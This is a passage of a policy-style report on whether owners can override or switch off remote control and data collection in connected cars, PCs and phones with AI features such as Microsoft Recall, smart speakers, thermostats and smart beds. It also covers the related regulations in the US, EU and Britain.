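The published summary of the letter doesn't make clear whether the buses can't accept a remote update or the maker has only agreed not to send one, which would be less reassuring. Britain also adopted UN regulations 155 and 156, which require makers to manage cybersecurity and software updates, in November 2025, according to *Buses*, a minister's written answer (Lightwood, 2026). The regulations are meant to make updates secure, but they don't give the owner a way to refuse the connection.

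### When the person with remote access is a partner

For many private motorists, someone they know is a more immediate threat than the car's maker. A car's app can show the car's location, lock and unlock it, sound the horn and sometimes start it. An abusive partner who has the app can track someone to a shelter or a new home without touching the car.

Changing a password only helps if the driver controls the account, and often the person tracking the car does. In 2023, The New York Times described a woman in Louisiana whose husband was tracking her Mercedes after she left him. She had a restraining order and a court had given her the use of the car, but Mercedes would not remove his access because the loan and title were in his name, which made him the customer. She eventually paid a mechanic to disconnect the system, which also disabled the navigation and the emergency call button.

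California's Senate Bill 1394, which became law in 2024, lets a driver end another person's remote access to the car. The driver sends the carmaker a request with proof of legal possession of the car, or a domestic violence restraining order that names the other person. The carmaker then has two business days to cut that person off. The law also provides for a control inside the car that lets the driver turn off remote access to its location.

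Here the driver may need protection from the owner, whereas in most of the cases so far the owner needs protection from someone else's control. Being the registered owner or account holder therefore no longer decides who should control remote access.

Two business days, or longer over a weekend, is a long time for someone who is leaving home tonight. The control inside the car is better because it avoids that wait, but a thief could also use it to stop the owner from finding the car. A password would keep thieves out, but it would also shut out a survivor who doesn't have it. It seems right to favour the survivor, who stands to lose more than the owner of a stolen car. An abuser can also notice that the app has stopped working, so the driver needs to be able to choose when to cut access.

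### General Motors and the data that cars send out

Remote access also lets carmakers collect data from cars. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary of collecting drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without proper consent. The cars recorded locations as often as every three seconds. GM sold data on hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. Many of the drivers had signed up for GM's Smart Driver feature, which it promoted as a way to assess their own driving habits.

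The FTC made its order final in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give location or driving behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For the order's full 20 years, it has to obtain drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. Owners in the United States also get these choices:

- They can ask for a copy of their data and have it deleted.
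- They can turn off the collection of precise location data, if the car has the technology to do so.
- They can opt out of the collection of location and driving behaviour data, with limited exceptions.

The order requires owners to opt in to a function that used to be on by default, and they can keep their driving habits private without giving up the whole connection. But these are software switches, so the driver can't see whether the car has stopped sending data. The driver has to rely on GM's compliance, which the FTC can enforce with penalties. The order binds only GM and doesn't limit its ability to send updates or commands.

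### What an offline vehicle loses

The most serious loss is the automatic emergency call. After a severe crash, a connected car can call for help and send its location even if everyone inside is unconscious. The EU has required this function, called eCall, in new car models since 2018. A workshop that disconnects the modem may also disable eCall, as happened with the Mercedes.

An emergency call doesn't require constant tracking. EU law forbids the basic eCall function from tracking the car in normal use, so it stays inactive until a crash or until somebody presses the button. A carmaker could give owners a switch that cuts all other remote connections and leaves this call working.

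An offline vehicle also misses remote repairs. Lynk & Co fixed the Z20's headlight fault over the air, but a disconnected Z20 would have kept the fault until its owner took it to a workshop. Security weaknesses would remain until a workshop visit too, although cutting the connection removes one way to exploit them. Speed assistance may also get worse because its maps go out of date.

Theft recovery needs a connection too, because the car has to report its position. Without one, remote heating, live traffic information and other features stop working, including some the owner may have paid for in advance. Bus companies lose data they use to predict breakdowns and run passengers' apps. EY described for Movia how remote diagnostics and updates help to maintain the buses but make operators more dependent on the makers' systems.

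### One switch or several

Some carmakers already offer both kinds of control. Tesla owners can use a setting in the car to block the phone app without affecting other connections, and can make separate choices about sharing data. Tesla will also deactivate the whole connection on request, but it has warned in its privacy notice that opting out of data collection may lead to reduced functionality, serious damage or "inoperability". Toyota lets American owners decline all its connected services, but they then lose automatic crash notification and the stolen-vehicle locator. The FTC's order requires GM to offer separate choices about data.

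For a full disconnection, the owner asks the company to shut off its own remote access and has to trust that it has done so. A hardware switch for the modem would remove the need for that trust, as long as the vehicle had no other antenna, but no large carmaker appears to fit such a switch.

With separate switches, the owner gives up much less. Someone who fears a former partner can block the app and keep the emergency call, and someone who dislikes being profiled by insurers can stop sharing data and still receive security fixes. But the switches all rely on the same software, so they offer little protection against the maker or an intruder who controls it. They therefore work well for the problems behind SB 1394 and the GM order, but poorly for Ruter's.

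A bus fleet that has to run in a crisis needs a way to cut remote access that the maker can't undo, such as a module the operator can isolate or a checkpoint the operator controls. The operator also needs to test this in advance, because a bus that depends on a distant server may stop working when the connection is lost. A private owner would benefit from separate switches for the app, location, driving data and updates, plus one hardware switch that cuts them all but leaves emergency calling on.

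## Microsoft Recall, AI on phones and microphone switches

Car owners who want to cut their car's connection usually have to trust software that the maker controls. Computer and phone owners have the same problem with AI features that read, listen or record. These features can't cause a crash, but it is harder to tell whether turning one off has worked, because a laptop looks much the same whether or not it is saving pictures of its screen.

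### The first version of Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves an image of the screen, so that users can search for things they have seen on their computer. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computers with a chip designed to run AI models. In outline, it works like this:

1. Every few seconds, the computer saves an image of the screen, which Microsoft calls a snapshot.
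2. Software on the computer reads any text in the image.
3. An AI model converts the text and the image into vectors, lists of numbers that are close to each other when the contents are similar.
4. The user types a description, such as "red barn", and Recall looks for the snapshots that match it best.

All of this happens on the computer, and Microsoft stressed that it never receives the snapshots, but thieves could still steal the data. *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall*, on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tested Recall before its release. He found that it kept the text from the snapshots in an unencrypted database in the user's folder, where even a program without administrator rights could read it. He then infected his computer with an infostealer, a common kind of malware that collects passwords and files. Microsoft's antivirus software detected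 it but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the malware had stolen the Recall data.

Recall was also on by default. According to Beaumont, the setup screens gave no direct way to refuse it. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* quotes a critic who worried about company executives, journalists with confidential sources, and people who share a computer with someone who might impersonate them.

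### What Microsoft changed

On 7 June 2024, less than three weeks after announcing Recall, Microsoft made it opt-in and added sign-in checks and more encryption, as described in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Six days later, Microsoft cancelled the public release planned for 18 June and limited Recall to volunteer testers. That September, it described a more thorough redesign in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). The first testers got the new version in November, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft enhanced Recall security, but will it be enough?* TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash* (2025) reported that the general release followed in April 2025, at first excluding the European Economic Area.

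| Change | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Off until the user turns it on | Recording people who don't know about it | Other people whose messages appear on the screen have no say |
| Face or fingerprint check to open Recall | Someone else using an unlocked computer | A PIN also works once Recall is set up |
| Encrypted data, unlocked only after the check | Malware copying the files | Malware can wait until the user opens Recall |
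| Processing in an isolated part of memory | Malware with administrator rights | Search results must leave that part to appear on the screen |
| Filter for passwords, card numbers and ID numbers | A leak of the most damaging data | The filter misses some of it |
| Option to remove Recall | Someone or something turning it back on | Windows may keep some leftover files for a while |

Windows already encrypted the whole disk on these computers, which protects a laptop stolen while it is switched off. But once the owner has signed in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware. In the redesigned Recall, a security chip protects the keys to Recall's data, and only code in the isolated part of memory can use them. Even an administrator's programs can't read that memory. After the face or fingerprint check, Recall decrypts only what the user asks for, and the permission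 expires after a time. Recall also limits how fast a program can send requests, to stop malware from copying the whole store at once.

The PIN is a more ordinary weakness, because partners, children and colleagues often know each other's PINs. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025) lists someone who knows or guesses the PIN as one of two main dangers. Microsoft kept the PIN so that a broken camera or fingerprint reader wouldn't lock people out of their data.

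Each user has to turn Recall on for their own account. An employer's IT department can block it but can't turn it on for staff. Users can pause Recall, delete snapshots, and exclude particular apps or websites. An icon near the clock shows whether Recall is saving, paused or filtering.

Removing Recall gives stronger protection than any of these settings, because an "off" setting leaves the program on the computer, where a family member or a faulty update could turn it on again. To remove it, the user unticks Recall in "Turn Windows features on or off". In Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft launches Recall to Windows 11 general availability*, Microsoft's Navjot Virk explains that after removal, Windows may temporarily keep copies of files that can't run by themselves.

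### Recall in 2026

The redesign fixed the flaw that Beaumont found, but researchers can still get data out. GeekWire (2026) reported in April on a new tool by Alexander Hagenah, a security expert at the Swiss stock exchange operator SIX. The tool copies snapshots as they pass through memory and needs no administrator rights. According to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*, Microsoft replied that this breaks no security boundary because the tool works only within a signed-in user's session.

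Both are partly right. Microsoft itself describes the window that displays the snapshots as untrusted, because it runs outside the isolated memory. Windows has also always let a user's programs read most of what the user can read. But Recall, unlike most programs, keeps a searchable history of everything that has been on the screen, so malware that would once have stolen today's open documents can also take months of bank statements, messages and medical results. For people with something to fear from this, leaving Recall off is better protection than its encryption.

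The filter also failed "in many cases" when The Register tested it in 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025). Microsoft's help page, *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, states that excluding a website works only in certain browsers, and that parts of the site can still end up in a snapshot if they appear in the browser's history, in a background tab or inside another page.

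Turning off Recall on one computer doesn't stop it from saving the same conversation on another. Kaspersky notes that if one participant in a chat uses Recall, it will save even photos that the sender meant to be seen only once. Schneier on Security's *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking Recall. Signal's Windows app marks its window as copyright-protected video, which Recall doesn't save. This third-party override works only as long as Recall skips windows marked this way, and it also blocks ordinary screenshots.

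In mid-2026 Microsoft still labelled Recall a preview, and fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it, according to GeekWire. In January, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed sources who said Microsoft considered the current version a failure and wanted to develop the idea further, perhaps under another name.

A possible successor, Context Vault, appeared in October. Microsoft is testing it under the name Project Pantheon. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that it takes no automatic screenshots and that users would have to install it themselves. They would save each web page, document or recording by hand and then search the collection by chatting with an AI model. Opting in for every item is a much clearer form of consent. However, WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that the app uses AI models in the cloud, whereas Recall keeps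 everything on the computer. Context Vault has no launch date, and Microsoft hasn't confirmed how it will protect the data.

### What "off" means on a phone

People who want to turn off AI on a phone may have any of four things in mind:

- **Hiding** the feature removes its button or icon. The software can still run.
- **Stopping the processing** means that the feature no longer reads messages, listens or produces anything.
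- **Keeping data on the device** lets the feature work, but sends nothing to the company's servers.
- **Removing** the software deletes it from the device.

Doing one of these doesn't necessarily achieve the others. Deleting an app, for example, doesn't delete what the company has already stored. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools Like Gemini, Apple Intelligence, Copilot* explains that "Unpin" only hides Microsoft's Copilot assistant on Windows, and that uninstalling the app doesn't remove Copilot from Word and Excel, where people have to disable it separately in each program.

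On phones, the three main AI systems are Google's Gemini, Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. A user can take Gemini's icon off the home screen, but that changes nothing else. The options that do more are these:

| | Gemini on Android | Apple Intelligence | Galaxy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the processing | Disconnect each app; withdraw access to notifications separately | One switch for everything, plus switches for some features | A switch for each tool, on one page |
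| Keep data on the phone | No general setting | No general setting, but some features always run on the phone | An on-device-only mode |
| Remove the software | Possible on some phones | Part of the operating system; turning it off can free storage | Part of Samsung's system software |

### Gemini and other apps

Gemini can make calls, send WhatsApp messages, set alarms and summarise emails by connecting to other apps. Google connects some of these apps automatically, and users can disconnect them one by one in the settings.

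A separate setting, Keep Activity, controls whether Google saves a history of the user's conversations with Gemini. It is on by default for adults. Notebookcheck reports that Google deletes the history after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, but that human reviewers see some conversations, and deleting the history doesn't delete those.

With Keep Activity off, conversations still leave the phone, and Google saves them for up to 72 hours to provide the service and process feedback, according to its help page. Gemini also stays connected to the phone's calling and messaging apps, WhatsApp and Utilities, which controls settings and alarms.

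Until July 2025, turning off Gemini's history also disconnected it from apps such as WhatsApp, according to Android Authority. Google then separated the two settings. In an email announcing the change, reproduced in Malwarebytes' *No thanks* (2025), Google promised that features people had already turned off would stay off. Google called the change good for users, and it did help those who wanted to set a timer by voice without agreeing to a stored history. But the history setting kept its label while no longer disconnecting the apps, so people who had relied on it to keep Gemini out of WhatsApp had to find another switch.

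WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, reports that if the sender dictates a message to Gemini, Google receives the text before WhatsApp encrypts it. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, likewise sends the dictated message and the recipient's number to Apple's servers. Apple says it doesn't keep the transcript unless the user has agreed to help improve Siri.

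By default, Gemini can't read incoming messages, but a user can let the Utilities app read out and answer notifications, including those from Signal. EFF couldn't find out from Google's documentation what happens to that text, and when it asked, Google's reply was too general to answer the question. Apple is clearer about its notification summaries, which it produces on the phone.

Access to apps will matter more as assistants do more in them. Google's privacy documentation now has a section on "screen automation in Android apps" (Google, 2026).

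### Apple Intelligence and Galaxy AI

Apple turned Apple Intelligence on by default in operating system updates, so people who never asked for it may have it. Consumer Reports lists separate switches for notification summaries, writing tools and image creation, so EFF's description of the setting as all-or-nothing is slightly too strong. However, the last two switches are hidden in the Screen Time menu, which most people associate with limiting children's phone use. There is no simple way to keep all of Apple's AI out of a particular app, such as a messenger or a therapist's app. Turning off Apple Intelligence doesn't turn off Siri.

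Apple Intelligence sends some requests to Apple's servers, where a system called Private Cloud Compute processes them. Apple designed the system not to keep users' data. Users have no switch that limits Apple Intelligence to the features that run on the phone.

Samsung's on-device-only mode turns off the features that need a large model in the cloud, so the user doesn't have to work out which ones they are. Consumer Reports found Samsung's AI the most straightforward to turn off of those it covered. Galaxy phones usually have Gemini too, though, and users still need Google's switches to control it.

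EFF wants phone makers to add an AI permission for each app, like the one for location. This would be an improvement because the operating system would block access to the data, and users would no longer have to search each assistant's menus. It would still be a software switch, and it would have to cover notifications too. Otherwise, the assistant could read messages there even if the user had blocked it from the messaging app.

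Users can do a rough test by putting the phone in aeroplane mode with Wi-Fi off. If a feature still works, it can run on the phone, but it may still send data when the phone reconnects.

### How much defaults matter

Microsoft's switch to opt-in probably changed how many people use Recall far more than the encryption did. The best-known meta-analysis on defaults, by Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The studies compared people who got an option unless they refused it with people who had to ask for it. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), which would raise the share of people with a feature from 40% to about 70%.

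The effect was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and a few studies found no effect. Striking results are easier to publish, so the true average may be lower.

Two older experiments show how defaults affect people's choices. In 2002 Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about more surveys. When people had to tick a box to say yes, 48% agreed, but 96% were counted as agreeing when they had to tick a box to say no. In 2003 Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42% chose to become donors, compared with 82% who remained donors when that was the default. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% said yes.

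That third group's result suggests that a default can also keep people from something they would choose if asked. The choice was hypothetical and concerned organ donation, so the result doesn't show how many people would want Recall. But it supports asking a direct question during setup, as Microsoft now does, and treating no answer as a no.

### Consent, unused protections and repeated prompts

The argument for opt-in is that recording someone's screen or voice needs their agreement, and people who never noticed a setting haven't agreed to it. EU data protection law likewise doesn't accept silence or a pre-ticked box as consent. In the 2002 experiment, about half of the people counted as agreeing under one default would probably not have agreed under the other. A company that cites the 96% as proof of what its customers want is citing a figure that mostly reflects the design of its form.

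The argument against leaving features off by default is that people also leave useful ones off. Twitter reported that only 2.3% of active accounts used two-factor authentication, a second check at login, in the second half of 2020. When Google automatically turned on a similar check for more than 150 million people, attackers broke into half as many of those accounts. Recall might help people with poor memory, who may be among the least likely to find it in a menu.

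This reply is strong for protections but weak for recording. A login check takes the user a few seconds and exposes nothing new, whereas Recall creates a new store of sensitive data. A user who doesn't want the login check can turn it off later, but they can't get back data that a thief has already copied. Emergency braking is on by default for a similar reason to the login check. Microsoft now follows this division within Recall, where recording is off until the user turns it on and the password filter is on from the start.

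Opt-in also gives companies a reason to keep asking. If a prompt offers only "Yes" and "Not now", a refusal lasts only until the next prompt. Suppose each prompt leads 5% of the people still without the feature to tap "Yes" because they are in a hurry or tired of being asked. After 20 prompts, 64% will have turned it on, although few of them changed their minds about it.

People seem to answer such prompts by reflex. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell showed 80,000 users of a privacy tool different versions of a consent request. The more a version resembled an ordinary licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it. Polite wording that stressed the choice was voluntary lowered acceptance, perhaps because it made people stop and think. These users had installed software to protect their privacy, so other people are unlikely to be more careful.

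A permanent "No" would largely solve this. The software would have to remember the refusal through updates, and the user could still turn the feature on in the settings.

### Phones with hardware switches

All the phone settings described so far depend on software. A few phones also have hardware switches, mainly for people who worry that malware has taken over the operating system and could ignore a mute setting.

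The Librem 5, from the US company Purism, has three switches on its side. The PinePhone, from the hardware community Pine64, has a row of switches under its back cover that are so small most people will need a pen or a small screwdriver to move them.

| Switch | What it turns off | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Librem 5: cameras and microphone | Both cameras and the built-in microphone | Calls and data connections, but nobody can hear the user |
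| Librem 5: Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Both radios | The mobile connection |
| Librem 5: mobile network | The modem | Wi-Fi |
| Librem 5: all three together | All of the above, plus satellite positioning and the motion, light and proximity sensors | The processor, screen, storage and speaker |
| PinePhone: modem | Mobile network and satellite positioning | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth |
| PinePhone: microphone | The built-in microphones | A microphone in a plugged-in headset |
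| PinePhone: separate switches for Wi-Fi with Bluetooth, and for each camera | The chip in question | Everything else |

The Librem 5 turns off the motion sensors because they can reveal more than movement. For example, researchers have recovered some speech from the vibrations a phone's gyroscope picks up.

The PinePhone's switches work in two ways. The modem switch controls a transistor that cuts the modem's power, and the microphone switch removes the voltage that the microphones need to produce a signal. The Wi-Fi and camera switches hold a pin on the chip at the voltage that means "off". Power may still reach the chip, but the phone's software can't change the pin's voltage. This is slightly weaker than cutting the power, because it relies on the chip to respond to the pin as its maker intended.

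If malware is running on a phone and the user switches off only the radios, the malware can keep recording sound and send it once the radios are back on. Switching off the microphone prevents the recording, but neither switch protects anything the phone has already stored.

### The Echo's microphone button and the setting Amazon withdrew

The best-known hardware control of this kind is the microphone button on Amazon's Echo speaker. The Echo listens for a wake word, normally "Alexa", and then sends what it hears to Amazon. Pressing the button turns the microphones off and a red light on. According to Amazon, the circuit can't power both at once, so the light can't be on while the microphones are working. A mute light controlled by software doesn't have this safeguard.

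After someone presses the button, the Echo still stays on the network, plays music started from the phone app, and sounds alarms. It can't hear a request to turn the microphones back on, so somebody has to walk over and press the button again. That makes the button reliable but defeats the purpose of a device people bought to use from across the room. Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed 17 smart speaker owners and 17 non-owners for a 2018 study and found that the owners rarely used such privacy controls.

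Some Echo owners had an alternative better suited to everyday use, a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With it on, the Echo converted speech to text itself and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon could still read people's requests, but it didn't get their voices or background sounds such as the television or children. Amazon withdrew the setting on 28 March 2025, telling customers that new AI features needed the processing power of its cloud. It moved those who had used the setting to "Don't save recordings", under which the Echo sends the audio to Amazon and Amazon deletes it after processing.

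The old setting kept the recordings in the house, while the new one relies on Amazon to delete them. Owners could refuse the change only by pressing the microphone button or unplugging the speaker. Amazon can't remove the button through an update, but pressing it turns off voice control entirely.

Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting. That is a reasonable argument against maintaining it, but weak evidence of how many people would have wanted it. The setting was off by default, worked on only three models, and was available only in the United States to people who used Alexa in English. The research on defaults predicts low use under those conditions even for a popular option.

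### Why most phones have no such switch

Phone makers rarely discuss why they leave out hardware switches, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Some are technical. A modern phone has several microphones and cameras, and a useful switch has to cut all of them. In many phones the modem shares a chip with the main processor, so a switch can't cut its power separately. The Librem 5's switch can because its modem sits on a removable card, which is one reason the phone is about twice as thick as an iPhone. Each moving switch also needs an opening that the maker has to seal against water.

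Phone makers have other reasons to leave out a switch. Someone who bumps it in a pocket may think the phone is broken, or be unable to call for help in an emergency. A thief could use it to cut off the modem and stop the owner from tracking the phone, although a thief can already turn many phones off. Few buyers seem to choose a phone for its switches, or more makers would offer them.

Phone makers offer software controls instead. Since 2021, Android has had a button that blocks the microphone or camera for all apps, and both Android and iPhones show a coloured dot while an app is using either. These controls address the more likely threat for most people, an ordinary app that listens when it shouldn't. They don't help a journalist or dissident whose phone a government has infected with spyware.

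The technical objections are weaker for the microphone than for the modem. Apple's recent laptops already disconnect the microphone in hardware when the lid is closed, and no software can reconnect it until the lid opens. Some iPads do the same when the user closes a compatible case. A phone has no lid, and its owner expects the microphone to work for calls and voice commands at any time, so the maker would have to add a switch that most owners would rarely use.

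## Thermostats and smart beds that owners could not control

When owners cannot control a heating or cooling system, they have to live with the temperature it produces. This is usually just uncomfortable, but it can be dangerous for people who are old or ill. In Colorado in 2022, an electricity company locked owners' thermostats. In 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres left some smart beds stuck at the wrong temperature.

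### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, the electricity company Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of 22,000 members of its AC Rewards programme in Colorado for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Temperatures outside were above 90°F (32°C), and thousands of members tried to turn up their air conditioning but couldn't.

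Members received $100 for joining and $25 a year. In return, Xcel could adjust their thermostats on the hottest days of summer, Boston 25 News reports. This is a form of demand response, in which customers use less electricity when supplies are short. Programmes of this kind typically work like this:

1. The electricity company sends a signal to the thermostats, often through the thermostat maker's server.
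2. Each thermostat raises its target temperature by a few degrees, so the air conditioner runs less.
3. An owner who is too hot can change the temperature back, which takes that home out of the event.
4. When the event is over, the thermostat returns to its usual settings.

That day, Xcel removed the third step. Tony Talarico, who was at his partner's home in Arvada, told Denver7 that they could normally override such an event, but this time the thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said it was the first time in the programme's six years that members had no override. He blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, combined with hot weather and heavy air conditioning use.

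Members had agreed, at least formally, that Xcel could lock their thermostats. Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022) reports that they could override Xcel's adjustments except during "energy emergencies". Romine stressed that the programme was voluntary and that members accepted some loss of control. But Talarico had no idea that Xcel could lock him out, and members had little reason to suspect it after six summers with a working override. He also took "emergency" to mean a danger to life or limb, such as a massive wildfire.

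Some members reported temperatures of up to 88°F (31°C) at home. A thermostat locked at 79°F should keep cooling until the room reaches 79°F, so these homes had either a higher locked setting or an air conditioner that couldn't keep up. Members could still shut the system off at the circuit breaker, but that didn't help because they wanted more cooling, which only the thermostat could turn on.

Neither Denver7 nor the Washington Examiner reports how much electricity the lock saved. If each of the 22,000 air conditioners drew one kilowatt less on average, the total saving was 22 megawatts. If a quarter of members would have overridden the event without the lock, the saving would have been 16.5 megawatts, so the lock added 5.5. Xcel could have saved the same 22 megawatts with the override left in place if it had signed up a total of about 29,300 members, or 2.3% of its 1.3 million customers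 in the state instead of 1.7%, but it would have had to recruit the extra members before the afternoon of the outage.

### Beds that depended on a server

Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress cover that heats or cools each side of a bed. Some owners also have a motorised base that raises the head or legs. The cover costs more than $2,000, according to Dexerto's *AWS crash causes $2,000 Smart Beds to overheat and get stuck upright* (2025), and a full set can cost over $7,000, plus a monthly subscription. A feature called Autopilot changes the temperature as the sleeper moves between sleep stages.

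Before October 2025, when the owner of an Eight Sleep smart bed tapped "cooler" on the phone, the command went over the internet to the company's servers and then to the bed, even if the phone and bed were a metre apart. Eight Sleep rented its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 20 October, AWS had a fault in its domain name system, which gives devices the numerical addresses of servers. The app stopped working, and the beds had no offline mode.

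One owner woke at 3 a.m. sweating and found that the buttons on the side of the bed didn't work either, according to Mugglehead's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep Pod users sweaty and confused* (2025). Others were stuck with the base tilted. SlashGear's *The Amazon Web Services Outage Even Broke People's Beds* reports that another owner wrote that one side of the bed was locked at 110°F (43°C). These accounts come from Reddit posts that nobody seems to have checked. If the last one is accurate, the heat could have been dangerous as well as uncomfortable, because skin can burn at 44°C after about six hours of contact.

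Owners could still pull the plug. That stops the heating, but it doesn't lower a tilted base, which needs power to move.

Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised the same day, and the company began sending out an "outage mode" the next day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). It lets the app connect to the bed over Bluetooth, which works at short range without the internet. Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes a fuller version, called Backup Mode, for the three most recent models. In this mode, owners can turn the bed on and off, change the temperature, flatten the base and silence alarms, but they can't set new alarms, and the bed doesn't switch itself on at its usual bedtime. Autopilot stops because it relies on the company's servers to work out which phase of sleep a person is in.

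Eight Sleep calls Backup Mode automatic, and it does turn on by itself when a bed loses its Wi-Fi connection for five minutes. But if the company's servers fail, its incident response team has to turn the mode on for the affected beds. An owner whose bed overheats at 3 a.m. during a server failure has to wait for someone at Eight Sleep to notice the problem and act. The bed would be safer if it offered Bluetooth control all the time, or whenever the server did not respond. The company's list of what works in Backup Mode also covers only the app, so an owner with a dead phone battery may have no control.

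### A decision and an accident

In Colorado, Xcel deliberately removed the override, and the thermostats worked as it had designed them to. Members had someone to complain to, and Xcel could have ended the lock at any moment. The Eight Sleep failure was unintended. Customers couldn't cool their beds because the controls depended on a remote server, and the company had built no other way to operate them.

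The two cases therefore need different remedies. Talarico needed a limit on what Xcel was allowed to do, or at least a clear warning before he joined. Bluetooth would not have helped him, because his thermostat was working and within reach. A contract guaranteeing bed owners the right to override would not have helped during the outage, because their commands could not reach the beds. A rule for remotely controlled appliances has to cover both the authority to overrule the system and the means of doing it.

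### What British and Californian rules require

Britain's government has drafted rules that address both. *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would apply in England, Wales and Scotland to home car chargers, home batteries and most electric heating, including heat pumps, storage heaters and hot water cylinders. California's Flexible Demand Appliance Standards began more narrowly, with the controls for swimming pool pumps and heaters. Pool pumps use a lot of electricity, and owners rarely care what time of day they run.

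| | Britain: heating (draft) | Britain: car chargers and home batteries (draft) | California: pool controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | At first use, the owner chooses which functions, if any, keep to off-peak hours | At first use, the owner accepts, changes or removes preset off-peak hours | A preset schedule applies until the owner changes it; sharing extra data needs consent |
| Override | The owner can override both the off-peak hours and remote control | The same | The owner can start and stop the equipment locally and change the schedule |
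| No network | Must still be able to heat rooms or water | Must still be able to charge; batteries must also supply power | No explicit rule, but the schedule and the start and stop control are local |
| Start date | 31 December 2027 | Chargers: six months after the regulations are made; batteries: 31 December 2027 | Applies to products made since 29 September 2025 |

The British draft gives owners the right to override remote control, with no exception for emergencies. A company running heat pumps under these rules couldn't lock owners out as Xcel did, because the manufacturer would have to build in an override that works during every event. The draft would not protect people with air conditioners, because it excludes air-to-air heat pumps, the type that blows warm or cool air into a room. It also doesn't cover beds, cookers or locks.

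Under the draft, an appliance must also ignore any signal or user input, including its owner's, that would put people or property at risk. This rule seems meant for hazards such as overheating, and it applies to the electricity company as well as the owner. In principle, a heat pump should reject a remote command that would leave a frail person in a freezing flat, but in practice it can measure the temperature and doesn't detect who is at home.

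The draft is less thorough on consent. It assumes that owners who let a company control their appliance have signed a "flexibility agreement". If an appliance comes with such an agreement, the manufacturer can configure the appliance to match and leave out the questions at first use. The owner may then never see the choice on the screen, but still has the right to override.

The protection against network failure also has a gap. An appliance that goes offline must still be able to carry out its primary function, which for a heat pump is heating rooms, but the draft doesn't expressly require that the owner be able to change the temperature while it is offline. The draft requires heating appliances to have a digital interface on a separate device, such as a phone, but not a knob or button on the appliance itself. A heat pump might therefore comply even if it kept heating at yesterday's setting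 and the app couldn't reach it, which is close to what happened to the beds.

The California Code of Regulations' *Appliance Specific Standards and Requirements* is better on this point. It requires "local manual control" for starting and stopping a pool's pump and heater, though it doesn't specify a physical switch. The preset schedule must keep them off between 4 and 9 p.m., and the controls must retain their schedule through a power cut of at least 72 hours. An Eight Sleep bed that can't start its own bedtime schedule without a server would fall short of this standard for pool equipment.

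California's standard for pool controls sets a default schedule that owners can change. Research on defaults suggests that many owners will probably keep it. Before the rule took effect, Struven, Helft and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Flexible Demand Standards for Pool Controls*, estimated for the state's energy commission that each control would save its owner $1,224 over the control's life. They expected the standard to move 682 gigawatt-hours a year away from peak times once every pool had a new control. pv magazine (2023) reported that the commission planned to start on a new type of appliance every six months, with water heaters among the next.

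### What is in force in Britain

Regulations from 2021 already require home car chargers in Britain to have an override and to charge without a network connection. The new draft regulations would absorb those rules, according to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*. The rules for heating and home batteries are not yet in force. In mid-2026, the government expected to bring the draft regulations to Parliament later that year, Payaca (2026) reports. Even if Parliament approves them on schedule, heat pumps sold before the end of 2027 will not need the override.

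A second set of British rules will cover companies that control devices remotely. These companies will need a licence from March 2028, and can apply from March 2027 if Parliament agrees. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) summarises guidance from the energy regulator, Ofgem, on treating licensed companies' customers fairly. Under the guidance, companies should let customers override remote control, make sure they know how, and ensure they can rely on the override when remote control malfunctions or "disrupts essential use". The guidance is advisory, and only the licence is enforceable.

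During the consultation, one respondent asked the government to add override rights to the "Principal Terms", which a company must make clear before a customer signs. The government refused, arguing that the appliance rules already require an override and that making companies responsible for it could give them the manufacturer's job. Others had warned that a longer list of terms would make the important ones harder to notice. Those are fair points about who builds the control, but they don't address Talarico's complaint that he hadn't known about the lock when he joined. One sentence at sign-up saying whether the customer can always override would have dealt with that.

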